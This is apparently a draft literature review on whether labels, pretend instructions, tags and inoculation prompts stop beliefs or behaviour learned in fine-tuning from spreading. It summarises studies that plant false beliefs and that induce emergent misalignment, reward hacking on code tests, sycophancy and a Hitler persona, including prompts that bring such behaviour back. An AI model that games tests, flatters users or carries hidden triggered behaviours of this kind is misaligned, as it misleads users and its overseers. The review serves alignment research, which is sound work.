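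Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about serious corrected errors, without giving them any documents. When a model clearly chose one version, it chose the erroneous one 45 per cent of the time, with an uncertainty range of 31 to 60 per cent. That range includes an even split, so the models may have been choosing at random between two wordings they had barely learned. They did no better when shown both versions, choosing the corrected one in 53 per cent of cases, and naming the legal act made no difference.

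When the prompt also gave the date of each version and the label that marked the correction, the four larger models chose the corrected text 99 to 100 per cent of the time. A label in the prompt can therefore decide which version a model chooses, even where training on the published record left the model with almost no preference for the right one.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of labels in training, because most of the erroneous copies had none. Researchers could isolate it using the retracted papers, about a fifth of which (some 2,600) mention the retraction. They could compare models' answers about the findings of these papers with their answers about the findings of retracted papers that carry no notice. The two groups would need to be similar in age, subject and number of citations, because a notorious retraction attracts commentary that teaches the model about the error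 apart from any notice in the paper.

---

This note is for whoever runs the project and isn't part of the section. I left out the study by Mayne, McKinney and others, which the brief requires, because the page tool marked the paper "not to be used". Under the plan, you decide whether that also covers the findings in the authors' post. I found no sign of that decision, so I wrote the section from the supplied pages, and it lacks the direct test of a fiction label. If you clear the findings, they need to be added to the section. If not, the items marked "(authors' post)" in later sections should be removed too.

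## The view that frames work when the model is told to pretend

Slocum and colleagues found a frame that kept false claims, including plausible ones, out of a model's answers. They told the model that the claims were false and that it had to act as if they were true. They put this instruction before training conversations much like those in which simply saying the claims were false had failed.

### Training under an instruction to pretend

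The system prompt of every training conversation contained the instruction and the whole universe context. In the cake example, the prompt would mark the 450°F story as false, and the model would then train on a reply that recommended 450°F to someone teaching apprentice chefs. For the test, the researchers removed the system prompt and asked their usual questions. The model no longer held the false claims of any class.

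This is a sharp contrast with the notice in the assistant's reply, which had left the plausible claims in the model's ordinary answers.

Telling the model to pretend worked only partly on documents. A preamble summarised the false story and told the model to pretend it was true for the sake of the document. Belief in egregious claims disappeared, and belief measured by the side-by-side comparison fell substantially, but some belief in the more plausible claims remained. Slocum and colleagues published these results as charts, so we know only roughly how much belief remained.

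The researchers suggest that models may be less critical of text in document form. Another possible reason is that chat models are heavily trained to follow system prompts, while a preamble to a document resembles any other text. Masking may also have contributed, since training only on the assistant's replies weakened planted beliefs but did not remove them. The researchers do not say whether they used masking in the pretend experiment.

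The test also covers only the model's default behaviour, with no system prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines inoculation prompts, which request an unwanted trait during training so that it appears less afterwards. In that work, a persona trained under a role-play prompt usually disappeared by default but returned under other system prompts. False claims learned under an instruction to pretend might return in the same way, for instance when a user asks for a story.

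### A role that absorbs the update

Slocum and colleagues think the instruction works by giving the model a role. They suppose that training then changes a part of the model used for role-play and leaves the part used for truthful answers alone, so a persona that does not aim at truth "absorbs" the false content. They call this likely, but it is a conjecture, because they did not look inside the model for separate parts or check where the changes went.

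Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested a related idea on behaviours. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to show one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins or agreeing with a user's wrong solution. Each training run used one of 15 system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models in all. The researchers then calculated how narrowly each habit had spread:

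narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Before training, the researchers also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its state without a system prompt, which they treat as its default persona. Habits tended to stay more closely tied to their training prompts when this distance was greater, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

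An intervention supports the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues first trained Qwen to respond under a "Playful Mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt, then trained it to reward hack under that prompt. Narrowness fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero, meaning that reward hacking spread fully to other prompts. If learned facts spread the way habits do, an instruction to pretend should keep them from spreading to other prompts, as long as it moves the model far enough from its default persona. But nobody has measured how far the instruction moves the model, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds when a document sets the context.

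Assigning a role does not always limit what a model learns. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes models trained to admit factual errors, in the hope that they would also admit to hidden objectives when questioned. A system prompt that told the model to admit factual errors made it less likely to develop this wider honesty, while one that gave it a persona of "uncompromising honesty" made it more likely to. This result is compatible with the account of Zhao and colleagues, since an honest persona is presumably close to an assistant's default.

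A role can even lead a model to state a false claim. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a forum post, reports fine-tuning the model on documents that say Qwen3 believes a certain claim and that the claim is false. The model partly came to fit this description, adopting harmless claims to a moderate degree and harmful ones much less. It adopted none when the same information appeared only in its prompt.

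### A prompt that leaves little to learn

The pretend instruction may work for the simpler reason that it contained the whole false story. The model could then predict the false answers from the prompt without changing what it would say in other contexts.

If the correct next token in a training text has probability p, a training step pushes up that token's score with a strength proportional to 1 − p. If the model gives "450" a probability of 2 per cent without the system prompt, the push is 0.98. If the prompt raises the probability to 95 per cent, the push is 0.05, about a twentieth as strong. These percentages are invented, but Slocum and colleagues found that an untrained model told to pretend a false claim was true did well on their open and multiple-choice questions. The prompt therefore already enabled the model to produce most of what it needed to say in the training conversations.

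*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument for training on preferences between answers. It measures how much more likely a prompt makes an answer y to a question x:

A = log p(y | x, with the prompt) − log p(y | x, without the prompt)

The larger A is, the less training signal remains for the weights to learn. With the invented cake figures, A is about 3.9. The paper applies the argument to unwanted behaviours, but the formula isn't specific to them.

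However, the longer disclaimer on documents also summarised the false story, and the model still absorbed the plausible claims. A summary should have made the content easier to predict, with or without an instruction to pretend. Perhaps the summary left too much unpredicted, since each document was full of invented names, figures and consequences. The model may also have relied less on a summary at the top of a document than on one in a system prompt.

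### One model for thousands of false facts

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, separated the prediction of content from the instruction to pretend. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) needs a new training run for each set of false facts, so they wanted a single model that would accept any fact placed in a tag in its prompt. They call the method prompt-conditioned SDF.

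Every training document followed a system prompt that stated one fact inside the tag, for example that a space probe had found Jupiter's Great Red Spot gone. The researchers masked the system prompt. The tag contained no statement that the fact was false and no instruction to pretend. The main training set drew on 1,025 false facts and had about 497,000 documents, including some on true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. It also had about 29,000 conversation examples. Some were ordinary questions that the original model had answered with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag, and these were meant to keep the model unchanged when the tag supplied nothing useful.

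In a separate series of runs, the researchers varied the number of training facts and then put false facts the model had never seen into the tag. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 0.09 before fine-tuning to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Each fact had 100 documents in every run, so the largest run also had a hundred times as many documents as the smallest. But adding more documents about the same facts seems to help much less. In another test, with 40 facts, increasing the documents per fact from 100 to 500 raised the rate at which the model believed a fact without mentioning the prompt only from 0.28 to 0.32.

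The model could have reduced its loss on each training document by storing the fact in its weights or by reading it from the tag. Its belief in the test facts was high even though they were new, so it must have learned to read the tag, following a general rule that is roughly "whatever the tag contains is true". It may also have stored the training facts.

Most of the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. Belief without mention of the prompt was lower for false claims from two public datasets. After 100 training facts, it was about 0.16 for those claims and 0.54 for the generator's facts. After 4,000, it was 0.6 and 0.76.

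Sutradhar and Roger wanted the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge, so it matters whether an answer mentions the prompt. After fine-tuning, the model still sometimes cited "the provided facts", so they added reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for using the fact without naming its source. They acknowledge that this could teach a model to hide the source without believing the fact any more firmly. After fine-tuning on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of the tagged facts, but it did so without mentioning the prompt in at most 20% of answers. It seems to have treated the tag mainly as an instruction to go along with, which is close to the pretence the method was supposed to avoid.

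### What remains when the tag is absent

A label should be judged by what the model believes without the tag. Sutradhar and Roger compared three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. With the tag, belief in the false facts was the same at all three rates. Without it, belief stayed at the untrained model's level at the lowest rate (6 × 10⁻⁵), but the model came to believe the false facts at the two higher rates. Whether the frame worked therefore depended on the learning rate.

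The conversations added to the training data also did a good deal to keep the model's ordinary behaviour intact. When the researchers trained on documents alone, the model "leaked" with no tag present at a rate of 0.56 at the lowest learning rate, and 0.67 and 0.77 at the higher ones, compared with 0.10 for ordinary SDF models, each trained on a single false fact without a tag. The researchers do not define a leak when they describe this test, and the ordinary SDF models do assert their own planted facts, so the figure probably measures something other than belief in the training facts. But a masked statement of the fact was clearly not enough on its own to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour.

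The low belief without the tag may also be partly due to the small number of documents per fact, no more than about 500 in the main training set. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models began to believe false claims only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, even though those documents carried only the meaningless tag. But the models and training settings differ, and the results at higher learning rates show that models could come to believe the facts. Training on the same mixture without the tags would show how much of the protection came from the tag.

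Sutradhar and Roger also looked for side effects inside the model. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activity at an intermediate layer into the words it points towards, and counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" and "wrong". When the original model had just read a false statement in its system prompt, the average count was 1.74 without the tag and 1.46 with it. In the fine-tuned models, the count was nearly zero with the tag, as intended, but it also fell to between 0.31 and 0.34 without it. Training had therefore weakened the models' internal response to falsehoods in a system prompt even when the tag was absent.

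### Reality separation

A model trained on confident documents about invented things might start to accept other invented things as real. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking whether a named entity was "real or fictional" and reading the probability of each word as the answer. For an entity e, they calculated:

p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

They averaged p(e) over three wordings of the question and three system prompts, none of which contained the tag. Reality separation is the mean p(e) over 24 real entities minus the mean p(e) over 24 fictional ones. A score of 1 means perfect discrimination and 0 means none.

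The test paired two sets of fictional entities with real ones of the same type. One set came from well-known fiction and included Hogwarts, paired with Eton College. The other was made up for the test and included the mineral orrenite, paired with olivine. The figures for ordinary SDF are averages over 25 models, each trained on one false fact.

| Model | Separation, known fiction | Separation, invented names | Mean p(e) of invented names |
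|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.116 |
| Ordinary SDF, one fact per model | 0.925 | 0.620 | 0.343 |

Both methods left the model's knowledge of famous fiction nearly intact, and confidence in real entities did not fall. The models mainly became less sceptical about unfamiliar names. After ordinary SDF on a single false fact, they put the probability that an invented entity was real at about one in three, compared with less than one in a hundred for the original model. The prompt-conditioned model was affected much less. Its 95 per cent interval for separation on invented names, 0.755 to 0.916, overlaps the original model's and is entirely above the ordinary SDF models' interval of 0.534 to 0.705.

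Reality separation measures general credulity, because the invented names were not in the training documents. A good score therefore does not show that a model rejects the particular falsehoods it trained on. The prompt-conditioned model's better score cannot be attributed to the tag alone, because that model also trained on the original model's ordinary answers and had at most about 500 documents per fact, while each ordinary SDF model trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

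### Masking, prediction or pretence

The experiments with frames differ in several ways at once:

| Frame in training | Masked | States the claim | Asks for pretence | Belief without the frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless tag on documents | Yes | No | No | High |
| Disclaimer with summary on documents | Not stated | Yes | No | High for plausible claims |
| Instruction to pretend, on documents | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Reduced |
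| Instruction to pretend, in conversations | Not stated | Yes | Yes | None |
| Fact in a tag on documents, with added conversations | Yes | Yes | No | Untrained level at the lowest learning rate |

Masking alone does not keep a claim out of a model's answers, since the standard method masks its meaningless tag and still plants beliefs. But a masked prefix affects how readily a model brings up what it has learned. Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that they stopped using the tag at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, because they wanted models to apply planted facts without a trigger. Leaving it out seemed to make the facts more generally available, but they offer this as practical advice and do not report a controlled comparison.

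Being able to predict the content may be enough under gentle training, judging by the low belief Sutradhar and Roger found without the tag. But the longer disclaimer also stated the claim, and it had little effect. Slocum and colleagues tried several ways to stop models bringing up the planted subject, including a masked summary of each document with no instruction to pretend. They say that some of these variants lowered belief but do not single out the summary.

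The best evidence that telling a model to pretend works comes from comparing two preambles added to training documents. Both summarised the false story, but only the one that told the model to pretend lowered its belief in plausible claims. The comparison is imperfect because that preamble also identified which parts of the story were untrue, and the researchers do not say whether they masked either preamble.

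An experiment that changes only the system prompt is still missing. Researchers would train models on identical conversations, with identical masking, under four prompts: no prompt, the false story alone, an instruction to pretend that does not reveal the story, and both together. If the story alone kept the claim out of later answers, prediction would be enough to explain the result without an absorbing role. If the instruction had the same effect without the story, the role itself would matter. Running all four conditions with the system prompt masked and unmasked would also show whether masking adds to the effect.

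---

This note is for whoever runs the project and isn't part of the section. I left out the masked-paragraph test marked "(authors' post)" because the supplied pages don't include it and I found no decision on whether the refusal of the related paper covers the test's findings.

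## The view that frames work, from prompts that stop trained behaviour spreading

Researchers have studied how framing in training affects a model's behaviour much more than how it affects its factual beliefs. A model trained on one kind of misconduct may start to show other kinds, but a training prompt that explains the misconduct can often prevent this. Whether a fiction label could similarly keep a model from believing a false claim depends on why such prompts work.

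### Insecure code for a class

The first evidence came from a control experiment by Betley and colleagues in 2025, which *Conditional misalignment* describes and repeats. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code that nobody had asked for. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. This spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct is called emergent misalignment.

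In the control, the insecure answers stayed the same, but users asked for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on secure programming. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request explained the flawed code without implying malice, since a helpful assistant would write such code for a teacher.

In the repeat experiment, some misconduct remained under particular prompts. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, such as what they thought about gender roles. When the same questions came with a remark about preparing class materials, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the remark. The effect was almost absent in GPT-4o, at 0.3 per cent.

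The teaching request also did not stop the models learning to write insecure code, which they produced about as often as models trained without the request (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025, *Inoculation Prompting*). This limits the comparison with fiction. If a model trains on stories in which bakers set the oven to 450°F, the false temperature corresponds to the insecure code, and a useful label would have to keep that temperature out of the model's ordinary answers.

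### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting turns the idea behind the teaching control into a general method. A developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, trains the model on the unchanged answers, and leaves the request out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues developed the method at the same time as Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, uses the name Tan suggested.

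In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues trained models on short mathematics problems whose answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an inoculation prompt, the models learned both habits. They then trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, one with an instruction to respond in Spanish and the other with an instruction to use capitals.

Each copy mostly learned the habit its prompt had not mentioned. When the researchers replaced the training prompt with a request to be helpful and concise, the first copy answered in capitalised English 75 per cent of the time, and the second answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalisation 96 per cent of the time. Neither combination had appeared in the training answers. But the first copy's rate fell to 35 per cent when the test prompt did not ask for concise answers.

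These prompts suppressed the habit shown in the training answers, which the teaching requests had not done. The difference may depend on what the prompt describes. When Tan and colleagues inoculated models against emergent misalignment with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the models became much less misaligned but kept writing insecure code. The researchers suggest this happened because the prompt targeted broad malice, not the coding habit. If so, a frame for a false claim would have to account for the claim itself, and a general remark about the kind of text might not be enough.

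Wichers and colleagues tested whether a model could still learn something useful from flawed answers. They trained Qwen-2-7B only on programs that cheated by returning the one output that a visible test checked for, using inoculation prompts that asked for such programs. With two of the four prompts, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. The researchers think it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions without adopting the cheating.

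Their experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, comes closest to factual claims. In the training data, users always proposed correct solutions to problems about greatest common divisors, and the assistant praised the users and confirmed the solutions. Google's Gemma 2B learned to confirm wrong solutions too. Most prompts that stated the solution was correct, or told the model to behave as if it were, reduced this effect. Prompts that told the model to *say* the user was correct worked poorly. Prompts that asked for praise reduced the praise, but mostly left the agreement as strong as before or made it stronger.

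### Which prompts work

An arbitrary change of prompt between training and use is not enough to stop trained behaviour spreading. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo prompt that closely resembled an effective prompt about coding errors but didn't mention the errors, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues had similarly poor results with unrelated instructions, such as a request to answer in English.

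Both teams favour the explanation already considered for the pretend instruction, that training has less to change when the prompt already elicits the content. Tan and colleagues tested part of this explanation by teaching a model what a prompt meant. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers under the Alice prompt, and it continued to speak Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the same training made it speak German as Bob too, so the Alice prompt worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned to associate Alice with German. The effect was weaker in a second version, in which Alice stood for capital letters.

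Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate prompt elicited the unwanted trait before training, and compared this with how well the prompt worked as an inoculation. The correlations were 0.57 for cheating on code in one model, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for abusive replies to Reddit posts, and 0.90 for a false pattern in restaurant reviews. Elicitation is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to which prompts will work.

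Some of Wichers and colleagues' results do not fit the account. None of the prompts made the untrained Qwen-2-7B cheat on code, yet using them in training reduced cheating. A worked example of cheating did not make Mixtral, another open model, cheat, but it worked well as an inoculation. Small changes of wording also had large effects. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Prompts that elicited a trait equally sometimes differed in how well they protected against it, so elicitation cannot be the whole explanation.

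### A formal model

Wichers and colleagues sketch the elicitation account in a formula. T(M, C) is how strongly a model M shows a trait in a context C, and T* is the level of the trait that the training data reward. M₀ is the model before training, and C₀ is an ordinary prompt. Cₛ is that prompt with an added instruction s, and Mₛ is the model after training with that instruction.

The formula depends on two assumptions. Training is supposed to bring the trait all the way to T* in the context where it takes place, so that T(Mₛ, Cₛ) = T*. The change under an ordinary prompt is then supposed to be a fraction k of the change under the training prompt. Together they give:

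T(Mₛ, C₀) − T(M₀, C₀) = k × [T* − T(M₀, Cₛ)]

The left side is the change that users see. The bracket is the distance that training still has to cover after the instruction's effect. If the instruction alone raises the trait to T*, the bracket is zero and the model's ordinary behaviour should not change. If the instruction raises the trait above T*, training should reduce it.

To test whether k stays roughly constant, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers written to show two chosen traits. For eight traits, including brevity and optimism, they compared the change in the two contexts under four combinations of training data and prompt. In these 32 comparisons, k was close to 1, and somewhat lower where the changes were large. The traits concerned style and attitude, so k could be quite different for a factual claim.

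In the same experiments, a prompt asking for brief answers kept brevity from spreading while the model still learned to be playful. But when the training answers were both empathetic and playful, a prompt asking for playfulness also kept the model from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic. Framing a novel as fiction could likewise keep its true details, along with its invented plot, from affecting the model's beliefs.

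### Prompts that bring the trait back

*Conditional misalignment* trained a model on answers that matched Hitler's biography, using the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The resulting role-play persona could return under other system prompts.

Models trained without that prompt called themselves Hitler in 31 per cent of answers when asked their name. With no system prompt, most of the inoculated models did so in 1 per cent of answers or fewer, but they did so in nearly all answers when the training prompt was restored. Some also gave that name under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different inoculation prompt, which mentioned a well-known twentieth-century person, worked better because only very similar wording brought the persona back.

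Harmless wording can also trigger misalignment. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" prompt became misaligned again when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", although the same words had no such effect on the original model.

One dataset in *Conditional misalignment* paired confident wrong answers to trivia questions with a prompt that asked for obviously incorrect answers. Under that prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 21.6 per cent of the time after training on trivia answers written by another model, and 11.6 per cent after training on answers it had written itself. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1. These results do not show whether the models' ordinary trivia answers became less accurate, which would be a closer parallel to fiction.

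*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation prompt, when it is used again, as a trigger that the model has learned, and describes a further stage of training to stop the trigger from working. In this stage, the model is given the inoculation prompt but trained on the answers it gives without it. With fiction, a developer would usually want the content to return when a user asks for a story set in an invented world, because the user expects that world's facts to hold in the story. It would be a problem if the content returned when the user had only asked for a truthful answer.

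### A frame made from a new token

Ordinary words have associations that a developer cannot fully control. To avoid these, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added a new token to a model's vocabulary and taught the model its meaning during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant.

The model was the 120-billion-parameter base version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. It trained on about 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems, along with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. The documents described the systems misbehaving in a quarantine mode, which the new token named, and behaving normally outside it. Many contained a transcript of bad advice with a researcher's comment that attributed the advice to the mode. After learning to hold conversations, the model trained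 on 18,447 examples of harmful financial, medical and sports advice, with system prompts that put it in quarantine mode. The researchers then tested it without the token.

| Training | Harmful advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Same system prompts, no documents about the mode | 49% | 41% |
| Documents about the mode, then the token as frame | 21% | 17% |

The frame evidently worked largely because of the documents, since the wording of the system prompt had no protective effect without them. Their subject also mattered. Documents in which the mode only made an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing, reduced misalignment less. They still reduced it, so part of the benefit may come simply from the model learning that the mode is a separate context.

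The frame was selective, in that the models still picked up harmless features of the training answers, such as writing in German or in Shakespearean prose. But with an ordinary inoculation prompt, the models gave harmful advice less often than with the frame and showed a similar rate of broader misalignment.

More documents did not always help. In a separate series of runs, the rate of harmful advice fell to 26 per cent with 300 million tokens of documents about the mode, but rose to 38 per cent with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the many descriptions of misbehaviour began to outweigh the statements confining it to the mode, but they did not test this. They also tried the settings they had tuned for the 120-billion-parameter model on two other models. The method failed in the one with 30 billion parameters and had mixed results in the one with 550 billion.

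Plain-English prompts also brought out behaviour that was meant to be confined to the token. Telling the model that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the rate of harmful advice from 21 to 51 per cent, and "simulation mode" raised it to 43 per cent. The same prompts had produced no harmful advice before the model was trained on it.

In a further experiment, O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the model for giving harmful advice and for following formatting rules, such as avoiding exclamation marks. The model came to associate misconduct partly with the format. Without the token, it gave misaligned answers more often when a question included formatting rules. The same rules made little difference to models trained with an ordinary inoculation prompt. The researchers suggest that those models had already associated misconduct with the prompt, while models trained with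 the token could still associate it with the format. A model trained on labelled stories could similarly associate their content with dialogue or narrative style, and the label would then have less effect than its author intended.

### Whether "this is fiction" raises the probability of a claim

A fiction heading, like an inoculation prompt, comes before the content. But the elicitation account also requires the heading to make the content more probable, which is doubtful for most specific claims. "This is fiction" makes invented names and unlikely events more probable in general, but it does not indicate which ones will follow. Characters in novels mostly bake cakes at normal temperatures, so the heading does little to shift a model's prediction from 350°F to 450°F, and the model must still learn the figure from training.

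The formula from Wichers and colleagues shows the difference. The figures in the table below are invented. They assume that, with no frame, the untrained model gives 450°F as its answer 2 per cent of the time, and that training on the documents raises this to 98 per cent.

| Frame in training | 450°F under the frame, before training | 450°F without the frame, after training (k = 1) | The same with k = 0.2 |
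|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 98% | – |
| Instruction to pretend, with the claim stated | 95% | 5% | 3% |
| "This is fiction" | 5% | 95% | 21% |
| "Bakers use 350°F, whatever follows" | 1% | 99% | 21% |

With k = 1, only the frame that states the claim protects against it. A label could also work if the model learned the content only as something that follows the label. In that case k would be low, as in the last column, and even an uninformative heading would help. The warnings that Slocum and colleagues put on plausible claims left belief almost unchanged. If those warnings did not make the claims predictable, this result would suggest that their k is high. No comparable figure exists for the word "fiction".

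If this account is right, more specific labels should work better. "Science fiction" makes faster-than-light travel likely, and the title of a famous novel makes its characters and places likely if the model has already learned the book. The title of an unknown novel doesn't make its invented facts likely, because the model hasn't learned them yet. The elicitation account therefore predicts that fiction labels will protect best against content that is typical of a genre or already familiar, and worst against new, plausible details.

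Researchers could test the first step of this argument without training anything, by measuring the probability a model assigns to each invented claim where it appears, with and without the heading, before the model is trained on the documents. If the heading hardly changed these probabilities but still kept the claims out of the model's answers after training, the elicitation account could not explain why the heading worked.

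The analogy has another weakness, whichever label is used. Models can speak Spanish before fine-tuning, so the training only has to change when they do it. O'Brien and colleagues raise a related concern about their own work, since their model probably knew the writing styles already and only had to select them. An invented fact, however, is new to the model. Unless the frame contains the fact, the model must store it in its weights to predict the text, and the experiments on behaviour don't show whether the fact would stay tied to the frame.

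### Warnings that describe and warnings that forbid

The same reasoning separates warnings that describe the training text from warnings that forbid its content. "The article below falsely claims that cakes bake at 450°F" should lead a model that understands it to predict "450" in the article, so the warning can work as an inoculation even though it denies the claim. "Do not recommend 450°F" would lead a model that obeys it to predict some other temperature, so the model would give the training text no more probability than it would without the warning.

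A prompt that forbids content, unlike one that describes it, also turns every training example containing that content into an example of disobedience. *Conditional misalignment* describes a method from Azarbal and colleagues that does the reverse. They collect answers given under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then train on those answers as if the prompts had permitted it, which teaches the model to behave well even with permission. By the same logic, training on bad content under a prohibition should teach a model to produce it even when told not to. Consistent with this, Enkhbayar's model reproduced code that had appeared under "DO NOT USE" warnings in its training data.

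The effect of an instruction on a model does not always depend on whether it is for or against something. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write lists of numbers while under an instruction to love owls. A copy trained on about 30,000 of these lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25 per cent of the time, up from about 10 per cent before training. A training prompt that told the copy it hated owls prevented the increase, and so did one that told it to love them, but one about loving birds did not. The researchers concluded that the word "owl" had become more prominent in the model, and that mentioning it mattered more than the attitude expressed. A prohibition that names a false claim might therefore give some protection just by repeating the claim's words, which a bare "this is fiction" does not do.

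## The view that models can learn which labels to trust

A bare "this is fiction" label doesn't make any particular invented fact easier to predict, so on the elicitation account it should give little protection. It might still work if text under that label has repeatedly disagreed with the rest of the training data, because a model could then learn to make less use of whatever appears there. The effect would come from this record of disagreement, so an arbitrary code with the same record could have the same effect.

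### Two tags and their records

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training can give a label such a record. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on answers to six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. In most of the data, a random string, or alias, replaced the person's name. Separate one-line documents, called definitions, linked aliases to names. Every definition also contained a tag, another random string, so the tag had no prior meaning for the model.

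In the first stage of training, about 1,000 aliases had definitions with a reliable tag, meaning that the answers to the training questions were true of the person named. About 1,000 others had definitions with an unreliable tag, and their answers were never true of the person named. The second stage contained only definitions, about 320 with each tag, for new aliases and new people. In the table's example, "qwerty" is the reliable tag and "plomzi" is the unreliable one.

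| Stage | Definition | Training question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | What did xyz do? Queen |
| 1 | plomzi abc Socrates | Where did abc live? UK |
| 2 | qwerty bgn Darwin | None |
| 2 | plomzi qwe Curie | None |

No alias appears in both stages, so the model can carry over only what it has learned about the tags. In the second stage, it trains on a definition of qwe as Curie, under the tag that always marked wrong definitions in the first stage, but it gets no training questions about qwe. The researchers then ask what qwe did and count "scientist" as correct, because a model that had accepted the definition would give that answer. They ask similar questions about bgn, whose definition had the reliable tag.

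The model answered more of these questions correctly when the definition had the reliable tag. The result held over 20 repetitions with new tags, aliases and groupings of the people. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training on the first set of documents changed how strongly the model absorbed the second. They describe the differences as small but significant and show their size only in graphs. The difference was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, although the model got fewer of those questions right overall.

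The training losses for definitions under the two tags were almost identical, so the model had learned to predict both kinds equally well, but it used one kind less when it answered questions. This is the best evidence that a model can learn a labelled sentence without fully adopting its content. However, in the first stage, the model did slightly worse on aliases with a wrong definition than on aliases with no definition, so the wrong definitions had some influence even where the training answers contradicted them.

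The researchers also skipped the first stage and replaced the random strings with tags that have an ordinary meaning, "is" and "is not". The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked for the name behind an alias, but not when asked about attributes such as the person's country. What the model had learned about the random tags in training therefore affected answers to questions that the ordinary meaning of "not" did not affect.

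### When the effect appears

The model learns to treat the tags differently only if they predict reliability. In other runs, the researchers varied how often definitions under the reliable tag were right and how often those under the unreliable tag were wrong. When both figures were 50 per cent, the model treated the tags alike, and it distinguished them more as the figures rose. At 95 per cent, the tag outweighed the evidence about individual aliases, so false definitions under the mostly reliable tag influenced the model's answers more than true definitions under the mostly unreliable one.

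The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. This may be partly because larger models have learned more about the people. A model that has never learned where Socrates lived cannot detect that "UK" contradicts the definition. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. On a harder set of questions about films and books, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed it.

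The effect also depended on word order. It appeared with the standard order of tag, alias, name, and with alias, tag, name. When the name came before the alias, the model could hardly answer direct questions about the alias, and the tags made no difference to those answers. This agrees with the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". When the tag came last, the effect disappeared on direct questions about names and was weaker on the ordinary questions. A note at the end of a story saying it was fiction is in a similar position.

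One result does not fit a simple account of trust. In the second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also included definitions under a third tag that the model had never seen. The model did better on direct questions about names when the definitions had this new tag than when they had the reliable one. The researchers say they cannot explain this. When they trained on all the data in a single stage, the model again did better with the reliable tag.

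The new tag's success makes it doubtful that the reliable tag gained any influence from its record of accuracy. This is less of a problem for the case of a fiction label, where the model would only have to learn to give the label less weight. The unreliable tag did worse on these questions than both the reliable tag and the new one. Perhaps the first stage made the model less responsive to both familiar tags, especially the unreliable one.

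### What training changes

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two explanations. The first concerns the gradient, which is the direction in which a training example shifts the model's weights. Let g₁ be the gradient of a definition and g₂ the gradient of a question about the same alias. Their cosine similarity is:

cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

If the value is high, a training step on the definition also improves the model's answer to the question. If it is near zero, the model can learn the definition with little effect on its answer. The researchers measured this after the first stage, using second-stage definitions that the model had not yet trained on. The gradients were more closely aligned under the reliable tag, so training on the first set of aliases had evidently changed what the model would learn from new ones.

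They suspect that the usual practice of training on small batches of examples encourages this alignment. Larger batches weakened the effect, and it almost disappeared when each training step used all the data. But larger batches also made the model worse at the whole task, so the test is inconclusive.

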